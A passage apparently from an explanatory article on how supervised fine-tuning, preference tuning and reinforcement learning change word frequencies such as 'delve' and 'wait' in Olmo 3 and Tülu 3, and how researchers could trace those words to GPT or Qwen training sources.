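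The order of the training stages matters too. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) counted "wait", which reasoning models often write when they reconsider a step. Reinforcement learning made the word about 2.5 times as frequent when it started directly from Olmo 3's base model, but only about 15% more frequent when it followed supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. A stage that adds few uses of a word in one model could therefore add many in another.

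No single training stage is responsible for all of these habits, and it is not yet known which stage is responsible for "delve" and "intricate". Researchers could easily make the missing count by giving each copy of Olmo 3 or Tülu 3 the same prompts, counting the words on a fixed list, and reporting how many times more frequent each word became at each stage.

The effect of supervised fine-tuning, the first step, would be the hardest to measure fairly. A base model continues raw text, while the later copies receive a request in a chat format, and the format itself may change the vocabulary. When Anand and colleagues gave base and instruct models raw text, a detector still flagged the instruct models' texts more often, by 31 to 90 percentage points in three model pairs. They concluded, however, that the format explained part of the original difference. The effect of preference tuning is easier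 to isolate because the later copies all take the same chat format.

Even a clear rise in ornate words during supervised fine-tuning would not show whose preferences caused it. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3's instruct model came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If "delve" became more common during fine-tuning, Olmo 3 may have copied it from these models, which OpenAI had already tuned on human preferences. Fine-tuning would then be the immediate cause, but the preferences of OpenAI's raters could be the original one.

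A rise in ornate words during Olmo 3's preference tuning would be no easier to trace to raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that in 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs could reward words Qwen3-32B tends to use, even though nobody had compared the responses. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

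Because Olmo's training data are public, researchers could trace the words to their sources by counting each word in the fine-tuning examples from each source, and in the preferred and rejected responses of each set of preference pairs. If "delve" were common only in examples from GPT-3.5, retraining Olmo 3 without those examples would show whether the word came from OpenAI's model.
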